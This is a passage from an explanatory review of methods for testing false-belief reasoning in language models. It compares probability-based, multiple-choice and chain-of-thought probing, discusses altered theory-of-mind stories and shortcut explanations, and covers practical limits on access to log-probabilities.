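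Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test does not show that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. They suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to strings correspond to its competence (what it knows), while its replies to prompts correspond to its performance (what it does with that knowledge in a particular setting). The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that their behaviour directly reflects their competence because, unlike people, they would not be helped to correct an error by extra time or resources. Hu and Levy reply that models can correct some errors when given worked examples or allowed to write out their reasoning, which suggests that the models had relevant information they were not using.

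The case for measuring probabilities directly is stronger for grammar than for false beliefs. In word prediction, researchers want to measure the probability of the next word, so the direct measure is correct by definition. The probability of "drawer" is only an indirect measure of belief attribution. It depends on how the model has processed the story, but also on word frequency and the other influences that make prior correction necessary. LM-probing may therefore give a distorted score even if it makes fewer demands on the model than MC-probing.

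The direct measure is not always more accurate than prompting, even for language. In a preliminary test in Chinese, text-davinci-003 was right on about 60% of sentence pairs under the direct measure and 80% under the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mainly on English may score a Chinese sentence inaccurately without other Chinese text before it, and that the prompts supplied this context.

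### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

Hu and Frank tested their prediction on 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two pairs of methods, each on two kinds of task.

In the first pair, the model either wrote an answer or received a "forced choice" between candidate answers. Despite its name, this forced choice is LM-probing, because Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the answer texts without showing them to the model. The tasks were completing patterns of digits and solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a coat when a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. (The coat costs $1.50, not $3.)

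The second pair compared direct probabilities with metalinguistic prompts on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and recognising which of two sentences is grammatical. Only the grammar task used labels, "1" and "2", so it is the closest to a comparison of LM-probing with MC-probing.

Hu and Frank expressed most gaps as a difference in log-odds, here the log-odds of a correct result rather than those of two candidate words:

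> demand gap = log [ *a* / (1 − *a*) ] − log [ *b* / (1 − *b*) ]

Here *a* is accuracy with the less demanding method and *b* is accuracy with the more demanding one. When the task was to predict the last word, they used the difference in that word's log-probability instead. They then tested whether the effect of the method changed with model size.

| Task | More demanding method | Test of whether the gap depends on size |
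|---|---|---|
| Digit patterns | Writing the answer | z = 2.63, p = .009 |
| Puzzles | Writing the answer | Not significant |
| Last word of a passage | Answering a question about the text | t = 7.65, p = .005 |
| Grammatical sentence | Choosing "1" or "2" | z = 2.00, p = .046 |

The gap was smaller for larger models in three of the four tasks. The result for grammar, which matters most here, is barely significant. The Pythia and OLMo models contributed little to it because they stayed close to 50% under the labelled prompt at every size. On the puzzles, larger models favoured the tempting answer more strongly, so performance did not simply improve with size.

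The amount of training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested ten versions of OLMo 7B saved during training. On the digit patterns and on predicting the last word of a passage, the less demanding method gave good results earlier, and the effect of training differed significantly between methods (p = .008 and p < .0001). A researcher who used only the more demanding method would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did.

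These results support the task-demand account, but the experiments did not include false-belief stories or instruction-tuned models. They also cannot show which demand caused a failure. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a demand is informal and relies on intuitive ideas such as understanding a question.

### When visible options help

MC-probing often overtakes LM-probing, so extra demands cannot be the only difference between the methods. If they were, the gap would just shrink to zero as models improved. *Models Know Models Best* compared label scoring with length-averaged text scoring for 22 models on eight datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five of the datasets, without worked examples.

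| Dataset | Labelled options | Answer text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap with one of two names or things) | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag (continuations of a passage) | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

The labelled format did better on questions, and text scoring did better when the answer continued a passage. Worked examples narrowed these gaps, but even ten often did not close them. Some of the difference on questions is unavoidable. For example, "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" makes little sense without the list of options, which LM-probing leaves out, so the model is at a disadvantage unrelated to its knowledge of science.

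The question about Mara's keys does not depend on a list in this way, because the story names both locations. Of the eight datasets, WinoGrande is probably the closest in form, since both candidates appear in the text, and text scoring did modestly better on it. But WinoGrande does not test beliefs, and the two methods differ both in whether the model sees the options and in whether the label or the text is scored.

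*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inferences, such as concluding from "some" that the speaker means "not all". Prompts gave higher accuracy than direct probabilities for nearly all models, except some smaller Flan-T5 models. The accuracies under the two methods were only weakly correlated, typically at about 0.10 to 0.25.

#### Answers that a model would rarely write

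In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) proposes one reason MC-probing can be the better measure. He tested whether models understand emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

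All 17 models were instruction-tuned and had between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters. Every one did better than chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences. The smaller models did worse when they had to choose between sentences labelled A and B, so instruction tuning alone had not given them the abilities the format requires. But in the Gemma 4 family, the models with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters did much better with the labelled choice, at least with one of the two prompts he tried.

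Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word unprompted. A model is therefore unlikely to write either sentence, which makes the difference between their probabilities a less reliable signal. In the labelled format, the emphasis is already in the prompt and the model only has to write "A" or "B".

He tested this by replacing the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with sentence probabilities, and the labelled choice did significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before. This supports his explanation, though random symbols may also be harder to read as emphasis.

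"Drawer" and "jar" are ordinary words that already appear in the story, so this problem should be smaller for Mara's keys. It could still matter if a story involves an unusual location, or if the researcher scores a long phrase that the model would normally word differently.

### Do both methods draw on the same knowledge?

The results so far may mean that MC-probing gives a noisier report of the preferences that LM-probing measures directly. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models can report their own probabilities in this way. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, 1,048 sentence pairs and eight prompts. When a prompt showed both sentences, they averaged the prompted preferences over both answer orders.

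All the models scored above chance under both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, and the larger ones did better with prompts. Pasternak found the reversal at a much smaller size in Gemma 4, so the size at which prompts become the better method varies.

The two methods agreed poorly on individual pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 means that two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they agree completely. If both methods were right for 90% of the pairs, chance alone would make them agree on 82%, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on 86.5%. About a third of each method's errors would then be on pairs the other method also got wrong.

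Song and colleagues also tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities by comparing each model with others. If a model reports its own preferences, its prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Instead, a model's prompted answers matched the probabilities of similar models about as well as its own. A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result.

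Song and colleagues conclude that models use real knowledge to answer questions about language, but that it differs from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities to text. Their finding is a null result, and they note that larger closed models might behave differently. Pasternak suggests that neither kind of knowledge has to be the "true" one. He compares probabilities to language production and prompted answers to comprehension, which can also differ in people.

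For false-belief stories, researchers should therefore not treat an MC answer as evidence of which location the model assigns a higher probability. Some information may affect the MC answer but have little effect on the word the model predicts after "Mara thinks the keys are in the", or vice versa.

### How instruction tuning changes the probabilities

Instruction tuning can make MC-probing easier for a model, but it also changes the probabilities that LM-probing uses. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models could tell plausible events from implausible ones. Probabilities worked well for both kinds of model, while most prompts gave results at or below chance for most models. But instruction tuning sometimes made the probabilities less sensitive to plausibility.

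Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest a related explanation for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which did best when it wrote its own answers. Further training may have made its probabilities less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Their study did not test this explanation.

Poor calibration need not reduce accuracy under LM-probing, which depends only on which answer is more probable. It matters how tuning changes the log-odds. Suppose that a base model gets both versions of the Mara story right, and compare two changes that tuning might make:

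| Model | False-belief story | True-belief control | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.5 | −0.3 | 100% | 0.8 |
| After tuning that multiplies the log-odds by 4 | +2.0 | −1.2 | 100% | 3.2 |
| After tuning that lowers the log-odds by 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 50% | 0.8 |

In the second row, the model has only become more confident, which makes its sensitivity to knowledge state four times as high, although it gets the same stories right. In the third row, the model has become biased toward the end location, which halves its accuracy but leaves its sensitivity unchanged. A comparison of a base model with its tuned version should therefore report both accuracy and sensitivity.

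Instruction tuning appears to have little net effect on LM-probing accuracy on false-belief stories. Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested whether model size, amount of training text and instruction tuning predicted accuracy across their 41 models, and only size was a significant predictor. This result averages over several model families, so it does not rule out gains in some models and losses in others.

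### A simple model of the gap

A small calculation shows why the gap between two scores says little about belief attribution by itself. Let *k* be the probability that a model tracks the character's belief in a given story, and *f* the probability that the test format passes this on to the recorded answer. With probability *kf* both succeed, and the answer is right. Otherwise, assume that the model guesses evenly between the two locations:

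> accuracy = *kf* + (1 − *kf*) / 2

| *k* | *f* | *kf* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 70% |

The first three rows describe the same ability seen through different formats. The second and fourth rows describe models that differ by a factor of two in how often they track the belief, yet they have the same score. Accuracy determines only the product:

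> *kf* = 2 × accuracy − 1

Suppose LM-probing gives 90% and MC-probing gives 70%. The products of *k* and *f* are then 0.8 and 0.4, so if *k* is the same for both methods, *f* is half as large for MC-probing. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, *k* is at least 0.8. If the scores were reversed, *f* would be half as large for LM-probing instead, but the bound on *k* would stay the same. The direction of the gap therefore shows which format loses more information, not how often the model tracks the belief.

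Reality questions in the same format can narrow the range. Suppose a model scores 70% on belief questions and 95% on reality questions. The reality score gives a product of 0.9, so *f* is at least 0.9. If the format works equally well for both kinds of question, *k* is between 0.40 and 0.44. The low belief score then reflects the model's difficulty with beliefs rather than with the format.

#### When failures are not even guesses

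The formula assumes that every failure becomes an even guess. In practice, a model may have a favourite answer. Let *s* be the share of failures in which it names the start location:

> false-belief accuracy = *kf* + (1 − *kf*) × *s*
>
> true-belief accuracy = *kf* + (1 − *kf*) × (1 − *s*)

With *kf* fixed at 0.4, the scores vary widely:

| Answer after a failure | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Average |
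|---|---|---|---|
| Always the end location (*s* = 0) | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Even guess (*s* = 0.5) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always the start location (*s* = 1) | 100% | 40% | 70% |

A test with only false-belief stories could give this model any score from 40% to 100%, depending on its bias. If the test has equal numbers of false-belief stories and controls, the bias cancels out and the average stays at 70%. A preference for label A also cancels out if the right answer is under A half of the time. This works only if *kf* and the bias are the same in both halves of the test.

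The two accuracies add up to 1 + *kf*. For GPT-4's ToMi scores from Wilf and colleagues (25.5% on false beliefs and 90.75% on true beliefs), *kf* is about 0.16. GPT-4 made no errors on the memory and reality questions, so the format seems to have caused very few errors. Under the assumptions behind this formula, GPT-4 rarely tracked the characters' beliefs in these stories.

The formula also fails when invalid answers count as wrong, and balancing the stories does not correct for this. A model with *kf* = 0.4 scores 55% instead of 70% if half of its failures produce invalid answers, and 40% if all of them do.

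The calculation also assumes that *k* is the same for both methods. It could differ if showing the options draws attention to the right location, and the results of Song and colleagues suggest that the two methods may use different knowledge. Low agreement alone does not show that they do. Suppose both methods score 90%. If the model tracks every belief but each format independently fails 20% of the time, leading to a guess, kappa is 0. If both formats work perfectly but the model fails to track 20% of the beliefs and guesses separately under each method, kappa is 0.44. A kappa of 0.25 is therefore compatible with a single underlying ability and two imperfect formats.

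## Does a high score show that a model attributes beliefs?

A high score shows that a model usually picks the right answer for one set of stories in one test format, but not whether it would still do so if the stories or the format changed. Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model succeeds with one method and fails with the other. Even a model that scores high with both methods may be relying on a pattern in the stories. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered nearly every belief question about a standard set of false-belief stories, but none when the containers in those stories were transparent. Some models from 2025 still make similar mistakes.

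### Two views of a disagreement between the methods

Suppose a model scores 90% with LM-probing and 60% with MC-probing. On the robustness view, which *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* defends, a model that can attribute beliefs should do well with every method, so the 60% is evidence against the model having this ability. Shapira and colleagues accept that the most favourable method may reveal a hidden ability, but think it reasonable to expect success with the others too. They also hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind test does not have theory of mind in general.

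The competence view draws on Hu and Levy's argument that failing a prompted test does not show a lack of knowledge. The model may have worked out what Mara believes but have trouble with labelled options. On this view, the 90% is the better estimate of its ability.

The robustness view can lead us to mistake trouble with a format for an inability to attribute beliefs. Someone who cannot read would fail any written false-belief test, but that wouldn't show that she can't tell what other people believe. Similarly, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct failed Steele and colleagues' second-order questions in plain text but not in chat format. The rule that one failed test shows an inability to attribute beliefs is also too strict for people. Human readers also made mistakes on Trott and colleagues' passages, and Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people did worse on altered false-belief stories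 than on the originals.

The competence view has the opposite weakness, because it favours whichever measurement gives the highest score. Suppose a model guesses on 100 two-option items in each of five formats, and a researcher keeps the best score. Each score will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best of the five will average about 56% if the results are independent. A bias can inflate the best score much more, as the word "thinks" did for OLMo 2 13B on false-belief stories.

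The competence view also needs a way to show that a model lacks an ability, or no failure could count against it. Memory and reality questions in the same format can help. GPT-4 answered all of these correctly in Wilf and colleagues' test, so even someone who holds the competence view should take the model's low false-belief score on ToMi seriously.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the right standard depends on the purpose of the test. If a model could harm people by misjudging someone's beliefs, its developers may need to know that it succeeds however complex the situation is. A scientist who wants to know what a model can do should instead isolate the ability from the test's other demands. The 60% could matter more to the developers and the 90% more to the scientist, if bias has not inflated it.

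### When both methods reward the same shortcut

Agreement between the methods would not show that a model attributes beliefs either, because both use the same stories. Suppose a model names the object's first location if the character leaves before the object moves, and its last location otherwise. This rule gives the right answer for the story about Mara's keys and for its true-belief control. The model would score 100% with both methods, although the rule does not depend on what Mara can see or what anyone has told her.

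A preference for familiar places can have the same effect, as in Hu and colleagues' example where Sally moves Anne's fork from the kitchen to the bedroom. To expose either shortcut, the researcher has to change the story, not the method, so that the shortcut and the character's belief lead to different answers.

#### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski's claim that theory of mind had emerged in language models was based on 40 stories. Keller and Eisenmann explain that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories for the study, so that models could not have memorised them. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

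Tomer Ullman's 2023 reply, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details in Kosinski's stories that determine what the character knows. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe it contained chocolate. In other versions, Sam cannot read, or she wrote the label herself. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ullman altered two of the 40 stories, producing eight new versions that text-davinci-003 failed.

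Eight versions of two stories can show that a model sometimes fails, but they are too few to measure how often, so Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes to all 40 stories wherever the changes fitted. With the original stories and the true-belief versions, this gave 183 items. They used MC-probing at temperature zero, with one worked example from ToMi to show the format. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the unexpected-transfer items, with each change adapted to the story about Mara's keys.

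| Version | Change to the keys story | Right answer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | drawer | 97.5% |
| Trusted testimony | Tom tells Mara that he has moved the keys | jar | 83.3% |
| Other person | The question is about Tom instead of Mara | jar | 68.8% |
| Transparent access | The drawer and the jar are transparent | jar | 0% |
| "In" becomes "on" | The keys are on top of the drawer, then on top of the jar | jar | 0% |

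A model that guessed would score about 50% on each version, so 0% suggests a consistent preference for the wrong answer. Some of the failures could also be invalid answers, which GPT-4 often gave in this format. But GPT-4 did not name the start location every time. It succeeded when another character told the protagonist about the move, so its answers reflected what the protagonist had heard but not what the protagonist could see.

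Newer models did better than older ones on the original stories but worse on the two hardest changes. The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% when "in" became "on". A growing tendency to name the start location would produce both trends, so the older model's higher scores on these changes do not show that it was better at working out what a character could see.

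Shapira and colleagues expected that LM-probing might give slightly different results for these altered stories, but they reported no LM-probing results for them. The stories therefore provide strong evidence that success on the originals did not carry over to slightly changed versions, but no evidence about whether the two methods agree on those versions.

#### Are the altered stories fair?

Altering a story can remove a shortcut, but it can also add a difficulty. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, point out that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it does not connect transparency with what Sam can see. It might still attribute the right belief if the story said that she saw the popcorn. People also did worse on altered stories in the 2024 experiment, but they did significantly better than the models.

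A story's wording can also mislead a model. In one story from *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". The engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues argue that "confusingly" leads the reader to expect a confused character. The writer also chose to mention the label, which someone watching the scene could overlook, and instruction tuning may encourage models to treat every detail as important.

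These objections make it harder to say why a model failed. Even so, a high score on the original stories does not show a general ability to attribute beliefs, because a model with that ability would have to account for ordinary facts, such as that people can see through glass.

### How newer models handle altered stories

In February 2026, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues published a larger set of changes in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven new scenarios and altered them in up to ten ways, five of which came from Ullman. With controls, this gave 1,088 questions. They tested six open-weight models, first asking for an answer directly and then using CoT-probing, which required the model to state the character's belief after each sentence. The table shows percentage accuracy on the questions that correspond to the false-belief test.

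| Version | Six-model average: direct | Six-model average: CoT | Llama 3 70B: direct | Llama 3 70B: CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2 | 89.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7 | 78.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Question about another character | 71.5 | 77.1 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Transparent container | 38.9 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| "In" becomes "on" | 32.9 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Label the character cannot read | 35.4 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 37.5 |

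Adding irrelevant details did not change Llama 3 70B's score and barely changed the average for direct answers, so extra text alone is unlikely to explain the much lower scores for transparent containers. CoT-probing raised the average by 22 points on unaltered stories but by only 4 points across all versions. A researcher who used only the unaltered stories would have greatly overestimated how much CoT-probing helps.

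The individual figures are imprecise because most are based on 8 to 14 questions per model. Llama 3 70B's score of 42.9% with transparent containers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 67%. The small samples also weaken the study's criterion for "limited" robustness, which is a score above 50% on at least five of the ten kinds of change. A model that guessed would meet it about a third of the time.

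The paper is from 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024. Nickel and colleagues left out models trained to reason before answering because they could not control the form of the reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested such models: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude. They also ran Claude with reasoning switched off. They wrote new stories for Ullman's changes, in case the models had learned the published ones, and graded both the answers and the explanations by hand.

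All the models got full marks on the ordinary Sally–Anne stories, except that Grok 3 mini scored 67% on the second-order ones. The stories were altered in seven ways, with two items for each. On five of these, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% of the points without it, while the other models got 85% or 90%. On the other two, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which earned half the points on one of them.

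One of these two kinds replaces "in" with "on". Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, but Claude classified this in its reasoning as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. The other kind is probably the transparent container, which comes just before this one in Ullman's series.

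De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because the solution requires picturing the scene, not because they cannot attribute beliefs. They did not test this explanation, but one could by adding a sentence such as "Adu sees the flower as soon as he enters." If the model then answered "suitcase", its original mistake would have been in working out what Adu could see. That result would fit GPT-4's success in 2023 on a story in which another character told the protagonist about the move. The phrase "classic false belief task" suggests that the model may instead have recognised the familiar plot and given its usual answer.

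The grading was also more generous than MC-probing would be. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. It received half the points, but MC-probing would have counted the first answer as wrong. The study predates GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the failures it reports may not apply to the strongest current models.

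### Scores for questions and scores for stories

Shapira and colleagues also point out that text-davinci-003 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories but only 10% on ToMi', their sentence-completion version of 30 ToMi stories with six questions each. They conclude that the model took a shortcut, recognising the pattern of the Sally–Anne story instead of working out what each character thought.

The contrast is much smaller than it looks, because the 10% is the share of stories for which the model answered all six questions correctly. The paper's appendix gives the scores for individual questions.

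| What has to be right | Text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| A reality question | 100% |
| A memory question | 96.6% |
| A first-order belief question | 61.6% |
| A second-order belief question | 25.0% |
| All questions about a story except the second-order ones | 20.6% |
| All six questions about a story | 10.3% |

Story-level scores fall quickly as the number of questions per story grows. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all six right for 53% of the stories, and a model that guesses between two locations does so for 1.6%. Kosinski's stories contain only first-order belief questions, so 61.6% is a fairer comparison than 10%, which reduces the gap from 77 points to about 25.

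It is also unclear which stories the 87% covers. The comparison is supposed to concern unexpected-transfer stories, the only kind in ToMi', but the 87% is probably an average over transfer and contents stories. When Shapira and colleagues reran Kosinski's code, the transfer stories gave 85% or 90%, depending on how they counted one borderline reply. The average over both kinds was 85% or 87.5%, compared with the 93% that Kosinski had reported.

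There is probably still a real difference, because ToMi' also includes true-belief items, which a model would get wrong if it always named the start location. The story-level scores also suggest that the model's errors are not independent. Each ToMi' story has two characters and one first-order question about each. If the errors were independent, the model would get both questions right in about 38% of stories. The published figures imply that it got both right in less than a quarter and exactly one right in about three quarters.

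A model that names the same location for both characters would produce this pattern whenever their beliefs differ. In one of the stories, Jackson leaves before Chloe moves a pair of boots, so only she knows where they are. Such a model gets half of the first-order questions right, which looks like partial success, but its story-level score is zero. Story-level scoring can therefore expose a shortcut that question-level scoring hides, though the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

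### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Passing all these tests would show that a model's answers match people's, but not that it used the same computation. People might, for example, use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to infer the cause of an action.

Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication. A program that looked up every product in a table could give the same answers as someone who had learned to multiply. If a product was missing, its developer could add it to the table, which would raise the program's score without changing how it worked. Hu and colleagues warn that something similar can happen with closed models if companies train them on published test items that the models failed, and they recommend using open models that do not change between tests.

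Kosinski argued instead that the models' success on tests psychologists use with children means either that theory of mind had emerged in the models or that the tests do not measure it in people. By this argument, anyone who accepts the tests for children but not for models needs a reason for treating the two differently.

Hu and colleagues answer with an analogy to the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a mark on its own forehead is taken to recognise its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. The test could still be valid for animals. Shapira and colleagues add that success on one theory-of-mind test can indicate a broader ability in people, but need not do so in models.

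The robot shows that Kosinski's two options are not the only ones. But someone who relies on behavioural evidence can use more than one test, and the robot would fail if someone put the dot on its arm. De Haan and colleagues follow Alan Turing in treating acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. They still count failures on altered stories as evidence against a model, because those failures appear in its answers.

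*ToMBench* (2024), a broad set of theory-of-mind tests, takes the same approach. GPT-4 did better than people on its false-belief items but averaged 75.3% across the abilities tested, against 86.1% for people. *ToMBench* requires consistent performance across tasks and abilities for human-level theory of mind, so the false-belief result alone is not enough.

LM-probing and MC-probing can both rule out some computations a model might be using, although neither can show directly which one it uses. A model that answers correctly on the original stories, the true-belief controls and the altered versions cannot be following the rule about who left before the object moved. A collection of such rules becomes a less plausible explanation for the answers as the stories become more varied and unfamiliar.

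Even a varied test can leave out part of what people do. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, distinguish between recognising that a situation calls for thinking about someone's beliefs and then reasoning correctly about them. They asked models how many levels of belief the questions in two existing tests involved. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, which suggests that the questions make it obvious what kind of reasoning they require.

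The question "Where does Mara think the keys are?" is the same hint to consider Mara's beliefs in both LM-probing and multiple-choice probing. In a conversation, Mara might say only that she is going to fetch her keys, and a helpful listener would have to realise without being asked that she is about to look in the wrong place.

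## Which method should be used, and how should the score be reported?

LM-probing suits base models, but researchers usually have to judge closed models and models that reason before answering by their written answers. Open-weight instruction-tuned models allow both methods, and researchers who use both should publish both scores. They should also choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, because picking the more favourable score afterwards overstates what the model can do.

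### Matching the method to the model

| Model | Main method | Useful second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LM-probing | Label scoring, with worked examples |
| Open-weight instruction-tuned model | LM-probing and MC-probing | Text scoring with the options visible |
| Closed model without access to probabilities | MC-probing from written replies | Free answers without options |
| Model that reasons before answering | CoT-probing | The same model with reasoning switched off, if possible |

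The purpose of the test can override this table. A researcher who wants to know whether a character's knowledge affects a model's predictions at all needs log-odds, so they need a model that provides them. Someone who wants to know what users will read should judge written replies, even if probabilities are available.

*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* shows how researchers handle small models. It covers versions of Llama, Phi and Mistral with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, including some base models. Such models often follow instructions poorly and may begin with a justification or never complete an answer. The researchers therefore listed two options and used label scoring, reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly after "Answer:". They calculated a response score for each question:

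> response score = P(right label) / [P(A) + P(B)]

The average response score differs from accuracy. If a model scores 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 on three questions, its average score is 0.40, but its accuracy is two thirds because it prefers the right label on two of them. Dividing by the sum of the label probabilities also hides how small that sum may be.

On false-belief questions, the base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.34 and the instruction-tuned version 0.22. On simple comprehension questions, the base version averaged 0.56 and the instruction-tuned version 0.85. In one false-belief item, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her cart, unaware that the manufacturer has recalled it. The options are that she pays for it or tells the store manager about the recall.

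A low score on such items could mean that the model ignores what Emily knows, or that instruction tuning may have made it more likely to choose responsible-sounding options. A true-belief control in which Emily has read about the recall would help separate these explanations. The study's "true belief" task doesn't do this, because it consists of factual questions about other stories, such as where a stethoscope was at the beginning.

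### Access to token probabilities

Researchers cannot use LM-probing or label scoring on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in late 2026. Both methods need log-probabilities, and according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for these unless "reasoning effort" is set to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Researchers can request log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only when those models answer without reasoning.

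Researchers also cannot set the temperature to zero while a model reasons, so they need to run each prompt several times to see how much the answers vary.

The interface may also not return all the probabilities required for LM-probing. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the token it wrote but produced a server error when they requested two or more alternatives. If the model writes "drawer" with a probability of 0.60, the researcher knows only that "jar" had a probability of at most 0.40 and cannot calculate the log-odds.

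Another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of probabilities came back empty when the model was forced to reply in a fixed format, which can prevent invalid answers. Both threads concern older models and may describe temporary faults, so a short trial is advisable before a study.

Access to log-probabilities can also depend on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user Jiri_Podivin reported that a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash failed through an OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them. The thread does not show whether Google's own interface or newer Gemini models provide them. Studies of closed models should therefore state the interface, model version, settings and date.

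### Probabilities before and after reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, a researcher could read the probability of "drawer" at two points:

> before reasoning: P(drawer | story, question)
>
> after reasoning: P(drawer | story, question, reasoning)

The probability measured before the model writes any reasoning shows what it would tend to answer immediately. The probability measured after the reasoning also depends on what the model has just written. If its reasoning ends with "so Mara still thinks the keys are in the drawer", the probability of "drawer" will be close to 1, even if the model could easily have written reasoning that led to "jar". LM-probing a reasoning model without any written reasoning, as in the study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, provides only the first measure.

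To estimate how often the model will reach each answer, the researcher has to run it several times and average the probabilities. Suppose that "drawer" has a probability of 0.99 at the end of seven runs and 0.01 at the end of three:

> (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.696

Probabilities are the right quantity to average across runs because each run is one of the ways the model can arrive at an answer. Each run looks almost certain, with log-odds of about +6.6 or −6.6. Averaging the log-odds would give +2.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86 and overstates how often the model answers "drawer". For two option orders, averaging log-odds is better because the aim is to remove a label preference. If the interface provides only text, the share of runs that end in "drawer", 70%, is nearly the same as the average probability.

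### Does written reasoning help?

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *ToMBench* that chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts almost never improved performance. They tested ten models on 2,860 questions, first asking for a choice directly and then asking for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in English, in per cent.

| Questions | Direct choice | CoT-probing |
|---|---|---|
| All six groups of abilities | 54.4 | 54.6 |
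| Belief | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| Knowledge | 34.0 | 40.8 |

The knowledge questions are an exception to the general conclusion. They test, among other things, whether a model understands what information each character has. The average on belief questions fell slightly, although better answers to knowledge questions might be expected to help with beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest that breaking a problem into steps does not help a model that lacks a robust theory of mind.

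For all models except the two versions of GPT-4, they shuffled the options five times and took the most frequent choice as the answer. They used only one order for GPT-4 because its answers had been very consistent in a trial. A vote over five orders can give a different score from a single reply. If a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, independently in each order, the vote is right 68% of the time.

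Later results are more favourable to CoT-probing. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) compared direct answers with CoT answers for four models on three datasets. CoT-probing gave higher false-belief accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons. The table shows the results for two of the models, along with results for Jeon and Lee's method, also called PICTURE.

| Model | Dataset | Direct answer | CoT | PICTURE |
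|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | BigTOM | 41.1 | 56.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | ToMi | 64.6 | 55.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | FANToM | 10.8 | 49.1 | 58.1 |
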